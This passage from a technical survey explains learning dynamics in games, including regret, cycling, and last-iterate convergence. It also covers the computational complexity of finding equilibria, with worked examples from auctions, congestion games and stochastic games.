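Since $u(\bar x,\bar y)$ lies between the two terms on the left, neither player can gain more than $(R_1+R_2)/T$ by abandoning their average strategy, so the averages form an approximate Nash equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to networks of players in which all players' payoffs add up to zero.

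The cancellation works only when one player's gain is the other's loss. Hartline's No-tie Rock-Paper-Scissors is an example where it isn't. Winning pays 1 and losing pays $-1$, but a tie gives each player $-6$. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third. They then tie a third of the time, so each earns $-2$ on average.

Suppose the players instead take turns best-responding, starting from rock against scissors. The second player switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors, and the first back to rock. Play goes through all six outcomes that aren't ties, then repeats. Each player wins half the rounds and earns 0 on average. The opponent plays each action equally often, so any fixed action would have earned $-2$ on average. Both players have done better than their best fixed action and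 have no regret, yet they never approach the Nash equilibrium. Each player uses each action one third of the time, as in the equilibrium, but their choices are correlated so that they never tie.

In another example, even the players' separate action frequencies do not form an equilibrium. Play alternates between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, so each player earns 0 on average. The best fixed action, rock, would also have earned 0, so regret is zero. Each player's average strategy is half paper and half scissors. If both players followed it independently, they would tie half the time and earn $-3$ on average, while a player who switched to rock would earn 0. The average strategies therefore have a utility loss of 3 in a game where a win is worth 1.

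A stricter standard, having no swap regret, rules this example out. Swap regret compares what a player earned with what they would have earned by replacing each action with some other action every time they used it. In the example, a player who replaced every paper with rock would have gained 2 in half the rounds. Play without swap regret leads to correlated equilibria, a smaller set, but Hartline notes that this set still contains the six-outcome cycle.

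### Cycles and chaos

Even in zero-sum games, the theorem covers only the players' average strategies, not the ones they use in each round. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied the round-by-round strategies for a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays the mixed strategy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights and another gives a form of gradient ascent. To make the analysis tractable, the researchers let the steps become infinitely small, so that play changes continuously.

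With infinitely small steps, the players in the $xy$ game circle the equilibrium, getting neither closer to it nor farther away. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that, in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions, almost every path similarly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Meanwhile, the players' average regret falls as $1/t$, which is an excellent rate.

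The proof combines two facts. The first is that a player's payoff from each action depends only on the opponent's strategy. So if we describe the state of the game by the accumulated payoff differences between actions, the motion preserves volume, and a cloud of starting points can never shrink to a single point. The second is that some quantity, like $x^2+y^2$ in the $xy$ game, stays constant along every path and stops the path from escaping to infinity. A theorem Poincaré proved in 1890 then implies that the paths return close to where they started. Players gradually abandon any actions that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. They converge to a point only if the game has a single equilibrium and nobody randomises in it.

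Finite steps make convergence worse, as they did for the players who spiralled outwards. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that when an equilibrium uses all actions, players who use multiplicative weights move away from it towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. They measured distance from the equilibrium by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The result holds even if the players' step sizes differ or decrease over time. When players draw random actions and learn from those, *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play concentrates near deterministic choices, whereas the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors gives all three actions equal probability.

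Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, added that the path is unpredictable. Each round of the $xy$ game with $\eta=0.1$ multiplies areas by 1.01, and two nearby starting points are twice as far apart after about 140 steps. The $xy$ game is still easy to forecast because the update is linear. For multiplicative weights, however, they proved Lyapunov chaos in the accumulated payoffs, so a tiny uncertainty about the starting state grows exponentially. A small error doubles in a time of order $1/\eta^2$ or less. An observer could predict the average of play quite well and still be unable to predict which side of the coin a player will favour in a given round.

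These theorems cover particular learning rules in finite games whose equilibria involve randomising. An auction with continuous private values is not a zero-sum game, and it typically has an equilibrium in which each bidder's value determines their bid. So cycling in matching pennies is a reason to ask for a proof that self-play converges in auctions, but it is poor evidence that self-play will cycle there.

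### Getting the current strategies to converge

Fairly small changes to the learning rule stop the spiral in the $xy$ game. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then uses that gradient to take the real step from the original point. The players end up at

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)y_t+\eta x_t .$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step now multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{0.9901}$, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.61 of its starting value. The method works because each player responds to where the opponent is about to be. Each step requires two gradient computations.

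Optimistic methods avoid the second computation by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, in effect guessing that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. Starting from $(1,0)$, the players are again at a distance of about 0.61 after 100 steps. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights also converges in its current strategies when the players choose probabilities. The proof is harder in this case because the probabilities must sum to 1.

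Regularisation changes the game instead. Moving the equilibrium to $x=y=1$ gives the payoff $(x-1)(y-1)$, and adding a small penalty on large numbers for each player turns it into $(x-1)(y-1)+0.05x^2-0.05y^2$. Ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 now converge at the same speed as the extragradient method, but to about $(1.09,0.89)$, the equilibrium of the altered game. Reducing the penalty brings that point closer to $(1,1)$ but slows convergence.

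According to Cai, Luo and colleagues, regularised methods can reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ rounds, provided the players tune the penalty to the total number of rounds in advance. This guarantee covers only the last round. They object that such a guarantee is too easy to satisfy, since players could run any no-regret rule, track their average strategy, and switch to it in the final round. If the players shrink the penalty gradually, the guarantee covers every round, but the gap to equilibrium falls only as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds.

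Cai and colleagues turn the same trick into a proper method. Every player runs a no-regret rule in private but always plays the running average of the rule's outputs. Since payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies, each player can work out what the payoffs would have been against the opponents' hidden outputs and feed those to the rule. The averages converge, so the strategies the players actually use do too. With $d$ actions, the gap to equilibrium after $T$ rounds is of order $(\log d)/T$ for every $T$.

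The method depends on linearity, which bid functions lack. In the uniform two-bidder auction, a bid of 0.3 wins with probability 0.75 against a rival who bids $0.4v$ and 0.5 against one who bids $0.6v$, or 0.625 on average. Against the average bid function, $0.5v$, it wins with probability 0.6. A bidder could avoid this problem by randomising between old bid functions instead of averaging them, but would then have to store them all.

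With some optimistic rules, the current strategies can converge very slowly. Optimistic multiplicative weights has excellent regret bounds, which grow only with the logarithm of the number of actions. But researchers could prove how fast its current strategies converge only with a constant that depends on the game and may be arbitrarily bad. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that better analysis cannot remove this dependence on the game.

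Their example is a game with two actions each. The row player pays the column player the amount in the table, where $\delta$ is a small number:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $\tfrac12+\delta$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Row 2 | $0$ | $1$ |

With $\delta=0.01$, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.990 in equilibrium, and the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.495. Starting from even odds, the column player first moves towards column 2, and the row player responds by playing row 1 almost always. Column 1 is now better for the column player, but by no more than $\delta$ per round, so the column player takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to come back. Meanwhile, row 1 builds up a lead over row 2 in the row player's running totals. When the column player passes the equilibrium, row 2 becomes the better choice, but row 1's lead takes roughly another $1/\delta$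 rounds to disappear. During that time the column player moves further past the equilibrium.

So even after about $1/\delta$ rounds, the gap is still at least some constant that does not depend on $\delta$. Because $\delta$ can be as small as we like, no single convergence rate holds for all such games. Optimistic gradient steps avoid this problem because once they have pushed the probability of row 1 up to 1, further good results for row 1 leave it at 1, so row 1 does not build up a lead that carries into later rounds. With these steps, the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ in every game of a given size.

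Optimistic multiplicative weights still comes close to equilibrium from time to time. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025) proves that in games with two actions each, the best of its first $T$ strategy pairs has a gap of at most order $T^{-1/6}$. For a pair picked at random from the run, no bound that shrinks as a power of $T$ holds. Someone who can measure utility loss could therefore stop near equilibrium, but stopping without measuring it might give a poor result. As of August 2026, the best attainable rate for current strategies in zero-sum games is still not fully understood, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

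### Learning from one's own payoffs alone

Most of these results assume that players see what every action would have earned. Fiegel and colleagues studied players who see only the payoff of the action they took and never the opponent's action. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies can still approach equilibrium at a rate of about $T^{-1/2}$. For the current strategies, they proved that no method can guarantee a rate better than $T^{-1/4}$ if we measure the gap to equilibrium by its root mean square. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes $10^4$ rounds for the average strategies and at least $10^8$ for the current ones.

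The proof uses a game in which one player's equilibrium strategy is a fair coin toss. Against a fair coin, both of the other player's actions earn the same, so that player learns nothing about which mixture is right. If the coin-tosser's strategy itself must approach equilibrium, the other player learns more and more slowly. This problem doesn't arise when only the average strategies must converge, because the coin-tosser can keep playing lopsided strategies, which are informative, as long as they balance out over time.

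Fiegel and colleagues also give methods that achieve the $T^{-1/4}$ rate up to logarithmic factors, and *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) achieves the same rate for a wider class of zero-sum games in which players choose points from convex sets. The slowdown disappears if players can observe each other's actions, because they can then estimate the whole payoff table. Researchers who run self-play in a simulator can give the learners this information, so the bound matters more for firms that learn to bid or set prices in a real market.

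## What worst-case complexity results say

Some bounds in the previous section hold for every learning rule of a certain kind, while complexity theorems cover every possible algorithm, including ones that compute an equilibrium from a description of the game without playing it. What such a theorem means for a sequential auction depends on which games it covers, how the games are represented, how precise the answer must be, and how fast the computing time grows.

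### The parts of a complexity claim

Theorists count the steps an algorithm takes on the game that slows it most among those with descriptions of length $L$. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, considers an algorithm good if it is polynomial, meaning that it needs at most $cL^k$ steps for some constants $c$ and $k$. A computer twice as fast can handle descriptions 41 per cent longer in the same time if the number of steps grows like $L^2$, but only one symbol longer if it grows like $2^L$.

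A class of games can be hard to solve even if a subclass of it is easy. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, but linear programming does so for zero-sum ones. So a hardness theorem about all finite games doesn't show that auctions are hard.

Worst-case complexity also depends on how the game is written down. Suppose several firms compete on price, and each firm's best price rises when its rivals raise theirs. If all firms start at the lowest price and keep switching to their best replies, prices only go up, so $d$ firms with $n$ possible prices reach an equilibrium within $dn$ steps. That is fast if the description lists every price. If it contains only the number $n$ and a short formula for profits, the bound grows exponentially with the number of digits in $n$. A million prices take only 20 binary digits to write, but the bound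 for two firms is two million steps.

For two firms, one method needs only about $(\log n)^2$ steps. But *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the number of firms can also grow, no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the short description unless a range of cryptographic assumptions are false.

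Theorists usually rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and ask for an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where $\varepsilon$ may stay fixed or may have to shrink as the games get larger. Some theorems concern exact equilibria, which are a different kind of problem because the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational with three or more players.

### Why Nash equilibrium is not an ordinary NP problem

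NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Roughgarden's example is a company that wants to choose a committee of 15 from its 150 employees, all compatible with one another. Checking a proposed committee takes 105 comparisons, but there are about $10^{20}$ possible committees. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

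Some questions about equilibria are NP-complete. To prove a theorem of Gilboa and Zemel, Roughgarden turns the committee problem into a two-player game. Each player names an employee and chooses to be nice or mean. Two nice players each receive 1 if they name different employees who get along, or $1+\tfrac{1}{30}$ if they name the same one. If the players name the same employee and only one player is mean, the mean player gains 15 and the nice player loses 15. Both players receive 0 in every other outcome.

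Two mean players are always in equilibrium, because neither can get a payoff above 0 by becoming nice, so finding some equilibrium of this game is trivial. But an equilibrium that gives both players at least $1+\tfrac{1}{450}$ exists exactly when the company has a compatible committee of fifteen. In that equilibrium, both players name committee members at random. Finding such an equilibrium is as hard as finding the committee.

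Theorists don't expect the general problem of finding any Nash equilibrium to be NP-hard, because Nash proved that every finite game has one. If it were NP-hard, a computer could quickly translate any problem in NP into a game whose equilibria reveal either a solution or the fact that there is none. When there is none, an equilibrium of that game would be a short proof of the fact, which anyone could check by repeating the translation and checking the equilibrium. Theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist (the conjecture that NP differs from coNP). The argument assumes that an equilibrium can be checked quickly, which is true for a finite game with a full payoff table but not for every auction.

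### Following a line to its end

Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed version", for problems that always have a solution, which an algorithm can find by following a path. The class is modeled on the Lemke-Howson algorithm for two-player games.

An action is in order if its player either doesn't use it or earns the most possible with it. In an equilibrium, all actions are in order. The Lemke-Howson algorithm lets one chosen action be out of order and changes one player's strategy at a time. In matching pennies, where the row player wants the coins to match, the chosen action could be the row player's heads. The row player starts with heads, and the column player's best reply is tails. The row player does better with tails against tails, so the row player mixes in tails until playing it half the time, which makes the column player indifferent.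 The column player then mixes in heads until playing it half the time, which makes heads a best reply for the row player again. All actions are now in order, so the players have reached the equilibrium.

Unless the payoffs contain numerical coincidences, every position between the start and end of such a walk has exactly one way forward and one way back. The walk therefore cannot branch or revisit a position, and because there are finitely many positions, it must end. In some families of games, the number of positions it visits before ending grows exponentially with the size of the game.

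A PPAD problem consists of a huge set of positions, a known starting position, and short programs that compute the next and previous positions from any given one, linking positions into lines. The task is to find a position where a line ends, or where a line other than the one from the known start begins. If each position has a label of 100 binary digits, a line can be about $10^{30}$ positions long, and following it at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class, whatever lines the programs produce.

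### The theorems for finite games

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games with four or more players, and Chen and Deng soon proved the same for two players. Chen, Deng and Teng then proved that finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is still PPAD-complete when $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. So unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of every two-player game in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$.

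The proof turns an arbitrary line-following problem into a map from a cube to itself whose fixed points lie only where lines end. Then it builds a game in which the players' probabilities of choosing each action compute that map at equilibrium. One part of the game does multiplication, by making player D's probability of playing 1 equal the product of A's and B's. Player C can bet that A and B will both play 1, or that D will play 1, and gets a payoff of 1 if the bet is correct. Player D wants to play 1 if C bets on A and B, and 0 if C bets on D.

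Suppose A and B each play 1 half the time, so a bet that both play 1 wins a quarter of the time. If D played 1 more often than that, C would bet on D, and D would switch to 0. If D played 1 less often, C would bet on A and B, and D would switch to 1. In equilibrium D plays 1 with probability exactly $\tfrac14$, the product of A's and B's probabilities. Roughgarden concedes that games built this way seem unlikely to arise in practice. But the theorems require only that such games exist, because one hard family is enough to make a whole class hard.

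Games that differ only slightly from the easy cases can be hard to solve. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two teams of two players when one team's gain is the other's loss and payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions. This result also applies when $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the size of the game.

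Lipton, Markakis and Mehta gave a faster method for fixed $\varepsilon$, which searches small samples of actions. Take an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ actions each, draw $k$ actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and let each player mix evenly over their own sample. The chance that this changes the payoff of a given action by more than $\varepsilon/2$ falls exponentially in $k\varepsilon^2$. With about $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ draws per player, there is a positive chance that every payoff stays within $\varepsilon/2$ at once, so some pair of samples of that size must be an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

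The algorithm tries every pair of samples, which takes $n^{O((\ln n)/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm is still impractical for large games. With a million actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each sample has about 1,380 actions, and there are more than $10^{9000}$ pairs to try.

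Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, assuming PPAD-ETH, finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game requires quasi-polynomial time for some fixed $\varepsilon$. PPAD-ETH is the hypothesis that finding the end of a line takes time exponential in the length of the programs that define the line, up to logarithmic factors. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ PPAD. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is close to the best possible for shrinking $\varepsilon$ too. That result also uses the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which says that even satisfying most of the constraints in a PPAD-complete problem is PPAD-hard. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture.

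*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best polynomial-time algorithm for two players reaches an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.31, almost a third of the distance between the worst and best payoffs. It also proves, assuming PPAD-ETH, that for every fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1, there is some number of players for which quasi-polynomial time is necessary.

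### Whether the assumption still stands

Nobody has proved that P differs from PPAD. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a PPAD problem, so a proof would also show that P differs from NP. That question was still open in late November 2026 (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026).

Some of the evidence that PPAD contains hard problems comes from cryptography. Researchers have constructed PPAD problems for which a fast algorithm would break assumptions that encryption relies on. Batziou and colleagues list many such results, including ones based on learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations, and a 2026 result by Choudhuri based on finding short vectors in a lattice. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis also proved that finding approximate fixed points takes exponential time for algorithms that can only evaluate the map at points of their choice.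 This is weaker evidence, because an algorithm that reads the map's program might do better.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Their algorithms solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a version of the proof verified by the proof checker Lean.

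PPAD-ETH is a different hypothesis from ETH, and the new algorithms do not refute it. They reduce the exponent by only logarithmic factors, and Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH already allows for such factors. The theorems of Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and of Chen, Deng and Teng do not depend on ETH.

### Auctions

Cai and Papadimitriou (2014) studied simultaneous second-price auctions, one for each item. The bidders have combinatorial values, so a set of items can be worth more or less to them than the total of the items' separate values. Finding an exact Bayes-Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in PP, a class that Bichler and colleagues describe as intractable even at very small sizes. Finding an approximate equilibrium is still NP-hard. The argument against NP-hardness in finite games doesn't apply here, because even checking a proposed equilibrium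 is hard in these auctions.

Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding an epsilon-equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction is PPAD-complete. Finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, a class for exact fixed points that also captures exact equilibria of three-player games, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes. The 2021 model has continuous, independent values and a finite list of bids. Its priors are subjective, so two bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival. For example, bidder 1 could be sure that everyone except bidder 2 has a value near zero, and would then respond to bidder 2 alone, while bidder 3 believes something else. Pieroth and colleagues remark that this contradicts the common prior, the shared and correct beliefs that auction theory normally assumes. The 2021 paper also has an efficient algorithm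 for a fixed number of bidders and bids.

Chen and Peng (2023) restored the common prior and found that the complexity depends on how the auctioneer breaks ties. If the tie-breaking rule is arbitrary and part of the input, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if the rule departs from a fair draw only when two or three bidders tie. If a fair draw settles every tie, as in the textbook auction, there is a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For each fixed $\varepsilon$, its running time is polynomial in the size of the auction, although the exponent may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Finding an approximate equilibrium is therefore not hard in the textbook auction, even when bidders' values come from different distributions.

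Other changes to the textbook model make the problem hard again. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper on correlated values that, with finitely many values and bids, it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists. NP-hardness is possible here because such an equilibrium may not exist. Chen, Kroer and Kumar proved PPAD-completeness for second-price auctions in which bidders scale down their bids to stay within a budget. Their theorem covers both exact equilibria and approximate ones whose $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the input grows.

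These theorems all concern bidders who make a single simultaneous decision, so they do not apply to the sequential auctions and elimination contests in the earlier sections.

### Stochastic games

Games with stages appear in complexity theory mostly as stochastic games, also called Markov games. Play moves through a set of states that everyone can see, and in each state the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. Pieroth and colleagues cite Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) for the result that a coarse correlated equilibrium is hard to compute in such games, although a linear program can find one for any one-shot game from its payoff table.

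The theorem covers only stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players' joint behaviour depends on the current state and not on the date or earlier play. Such equilibria are hard to find, even approximately, in games with no last round and discounted future payoffs. This holds even for two players who take turns, with a constant $\varepsilon$ and a constant discount factor.

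The hardness comes from requiring players to follow the same rule at every date, not from the length of the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, rounds after the 44th carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight on payoffs, so the players could almost treat the game as finite. In a finite game, they can solve the last stage in every state with a linear program, put the resulting payoffs into the stage before, and work backwards. This produces behaviour that depends on the date, so it is not stationary. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give an algorithm that learns such date-dependent equilibria in polynomial time.

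The hardness result therefore does not apply to games with few stages. The easy backward method, however, doesn't cover sequential auctions, because the bidders' values are private and no state is visible to everyone. The method also finds coarse correlated equilibria, not Nash equilibria. Finding a Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-hard for finite games with few stages as a class, because every one-shot game is a one-stage game.

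*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves further hardness results for games in which a single player controls how the state changes. One of these results, for constant accuracy, assumes a version of the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

### Where the size comes from

In a first-price auction with two bidders, 64 possible values and 64 possible bids, a pure strategy picks one bid for each value, so each bidder has $64^{64}$, or about $4\times10^{115}$, pure strategies. A payoff table with a row for each of them would be too large to store, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the table's size would be useless.

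No one needs the table, though. A randomised strategy can give the probability $s(b\mid v)$ of each bid at each value, which takes only $64\times 64=4096$ numbers. If $f(v)$ is the probability of value $v$, and $W(b)$ is the probability that a bid of $b$ wins, the expected payoff is

$$\sum_{v}\sum_{b} f(v)\,s(b\mid v)\,(v-b)\,W(b).$$

The 64 numbers $W(b)$ contain everything a bidder needs to know about the rival, and finding the best bid at each value takes 64 comparisons. The number of pure strategies is huge because of the choice of notation.

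Adding bidders makes this problem only slightly harder. With ten bidders, a table of payoffs for every combination of bids would have $64^{10}$ entries per bidder, about $10^{18}$. The table is unnecessary because only the highest rival bid affects a bidder's payoff, and with independent values the chance of beating all nine rivals is the product of the chances of beating each. Storing ten different strategies takes 40,960 numbers.

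Adding items makes the problem much harder if the items interact. A bidder who bids separately on ten items, with 64 possible bids on each, has $64^{10}$ combinations of bids for each possible valuation. When values are combinatorial, the bidder cannot choose the ten bids one at a time. Cai and Papadimitriou proved their theorem in this setting.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with each round of a game. In a sequential auction with announced prices, a bid in the second round may depend on the bidder's value, their first bid and the first price, so a full table of bid probabilities has up to $64^4$ entries, almost 17 million. Each further round adds another bid and another price, which makes the table 4,096 times larger, so the third round needs up to about 69 billion entries. These are upper limits, and an equilibrium strategy can be much simpler. In the three-bidder example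 with uniform values, the equilibrium bid in the second round is half the bidder's value, whatever the first price was.

These counts are all for particular games, and a particular game has no asymptotic complexity, because a program can store its equilibrium and print it. A theorem about auctions in which the number of bidders or items grows without limit therefore implies nothing about an auction with three bidders and two items.

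OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) settled a question about how running time grows with input size, but it doesn't speed up the solution of any formula that a computer could store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm's fastest version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

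In a continuous auction with three bidders and two objects, the numbers of bidders and objects are fixed, so only the required accuracy can increase. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires finer grids or larger neural networks. Pieroth and colleagues accept that the hardness results limit the size of games that anyone can analyse, but most models in the economic literature have few stages and only one or two numbers to choose at each.

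## Why neither question settles the other

Many computer scientists take the hardness theorems as a reason to doubt that players can reach an equilibrium by learning. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, quote Kamal Jain's version of the argument: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." Hartline reasons that people and groups turn inputs into actions, which makes them algorithms, so they cannot find what no algorithm can find. Ahunbay and colleagues treat hardness as evidence that gradient dynamics converge slowly, if at all. But Pieroth and colleagues call the two questions distinct.

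### What follows from a hardness theorem

For two-player games with a payoff table, the argument runs as follows.

1. Unless P = PPAD, no algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of every such game in time polynomial in the size of the table and $1/\varepsilon$.
2. Self-play is an algorithm, because one computer can run both players. With $n$ actions each, computing both gradients takes about $2n^2$ multiplications, so a round is cheap.
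3. If self-play came within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in polynomially many rounds in every such game, then running it would be the fast algorithm that step 1 excludes.

So for every self-play rule whose rounds take polynomial time to compute, there are two-player games in which it needs more than polynomially many rounds to get close to an equilibrium, or never gets close. This also covers rules that only pass near an equilibrium from time to time, because the computer can calculate both players' utility loss after each round and stop when both are small. If the players sample their gradients, self-play is a randomised algorithm, so step 1 must also assume that randomised algorithms can't solve PPAD problems in polynomial time.

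*On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to prove limits on no-regret learning. After $T$ rounds, the players' record of play is a mixture of at most $T$ pairs of independent strategies. Finding some coarse correlated equilibrium is easy, but finding one that mixes only a few pairs is hard. No-regret players therefore can't always reach low regret in a few rounds.

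The hardness theorems do not determine whether self-play converges eventually, because they are all consistent with a rule that always reaches equilibrium but sometimes takes $2^n$ rounds.

It also doesn't carry over to a smaller class of games, since step 1 may be false there. Step 1 is false for two-player zero-sum games, and Chen and Peng's approximation scheme shows that it is false for first-price auctions with a common prior and fair tie-breaking, for any fixed $\varepsilon$. Ahunbay and colleagues set the hardness results aside for the auctions they study, in which everyone knows the values and one can write down an equilibrium immediately.

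The argument also doesn't identify any specific game on which a fast rule fails. If the rule failed on only finitely many games in a hard class, a program could store the equilibria of those games and solve the whole class quickly. The rule must therefore fail on infinitely many games in the class, but a particular game may not be among them.

Hartline's argument is therefore sound as a claim about fast learning across a whole hard class, and Pieroth and colleagues are right that it doesn't decide what happens in their auctions and contests. But if hardness for a class is no evidence against self-play in a three-bidder auction, then success in that auction is weak evidence that self-play will stay fast as the number of bidders and objects grows.

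### All four combinations occur

A class of games can be easy or hard, and a given learning rule can converge in it or not. Each combination has a standard example:

| | The rule converges | The rule does not converge |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium easy to compute** | Gradient steps in strongly monotone games | Gradient steps in zero-sum games (current strategies) |
| **Equilibrium hard to compute** | Better replies in congestion games | Multiplicative weights in finite games with arbitrary payoffs |

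Suppose two firms choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1-q_1-q_2$, and production is free. Firm 1 earns $q_1(1-q_1-q_2)$, so its gradient is $1-2q_1-q_2$, and in equilibrium each firm produces $\tfrac13$. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1, each round multiplies the sum of their deviations from $\tfrac13$ by 0.7 and the difference between them by 0.9. After 100 rounds, less than 0.003 per cent of the original distance from equilibrium is left.

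This game is strongly monotone. If $F(x)$ lists every player's own gradient at the strategies $x$, strong monotonicity requires a constant $m>0$ with

$$\langle F(x)-F(y),\,x-y\rangle \le -m\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

for all $x$ and $y$. Gradient steps then pull any two starting points together, if the steps are small enough. Here $m=1$ works. The learning rule is itself a fast way to compute the equilibrium, so the two questions have the same answer in this corner of the table.

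In the $xy$ game the equilibrium is obvious, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. So a learning rule's failure to converge doesn't show that the equilibrium is hard to compute.

Congestion games are a useful example. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the payoff from each resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes per driver on it, and road B, which always takes 25. If all three take A, each needs 30 minutes. One driver can save 5 minutes by switching to B, and after that nobody can gain by switching.

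Rosenthal proved that such switching always ends. For each resource $r$, let $c_r(k)$ be its cost with $k$ users and $n_r$ its current number of users, and define

$$\Phi=\sum_r\sum_{k=1}^{n_r}c_r(k).$$

When a driver leaves a road, that road's sum loses its last term, which equals the driver's cost there. Joining another road adds the driver's new cost. So $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as the driver's own cost, from 60 to 55 in the example. If players switch one at a time, and only when it lowers their own cost, $\Phi$ falls with each move. This means no combination of choices can recur, and there are finitely many, so the players must reach an equilibrium.

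Yet finding an equilibrium in which nobody randomises is hard for congestion games in general. As *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) recounts, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that the problem is PLS-complete. PLS ("polynomial local search") is the class of problems whose solutions are points that no small change improves, where an algorithm can quickly check for an improvement. Theorists believe that no fast algorithm solves every problem in PLS. Even if one does, players who keep switching to better replies can take exponentially long to reach equilibrium. In some congestion games, according to *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011), this happens from almost every starting point, whichever improving moves the players make.

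With $n$ players, $m$ resources and whole-number costs of at most $C$, the potential $\Phi$ can't exceed $nmC$, and each move lowers it by at least 1. Ten drivers on 20 roads with costs of up to 100 minutes therefore settle within 20,000 moves. Exponentially many moves require costs that span an enormous range, but even the largest of these costs take little space to write down.

The way we measure approximation matters too. If players move only when they save at least $\varepsilon$, each move lowers $\Phi$ by at least $\varepsilon$, so they reach an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium within $nmC/\varepsilon$ moves. But finding a state in which nobody can cut their cost by some constant factor is again PLS-complete, as Skopalik and Vöcking proved. The two measures differ because a player whose costs are tiny may be able to halve them while saving much less than $\varepsilon$.

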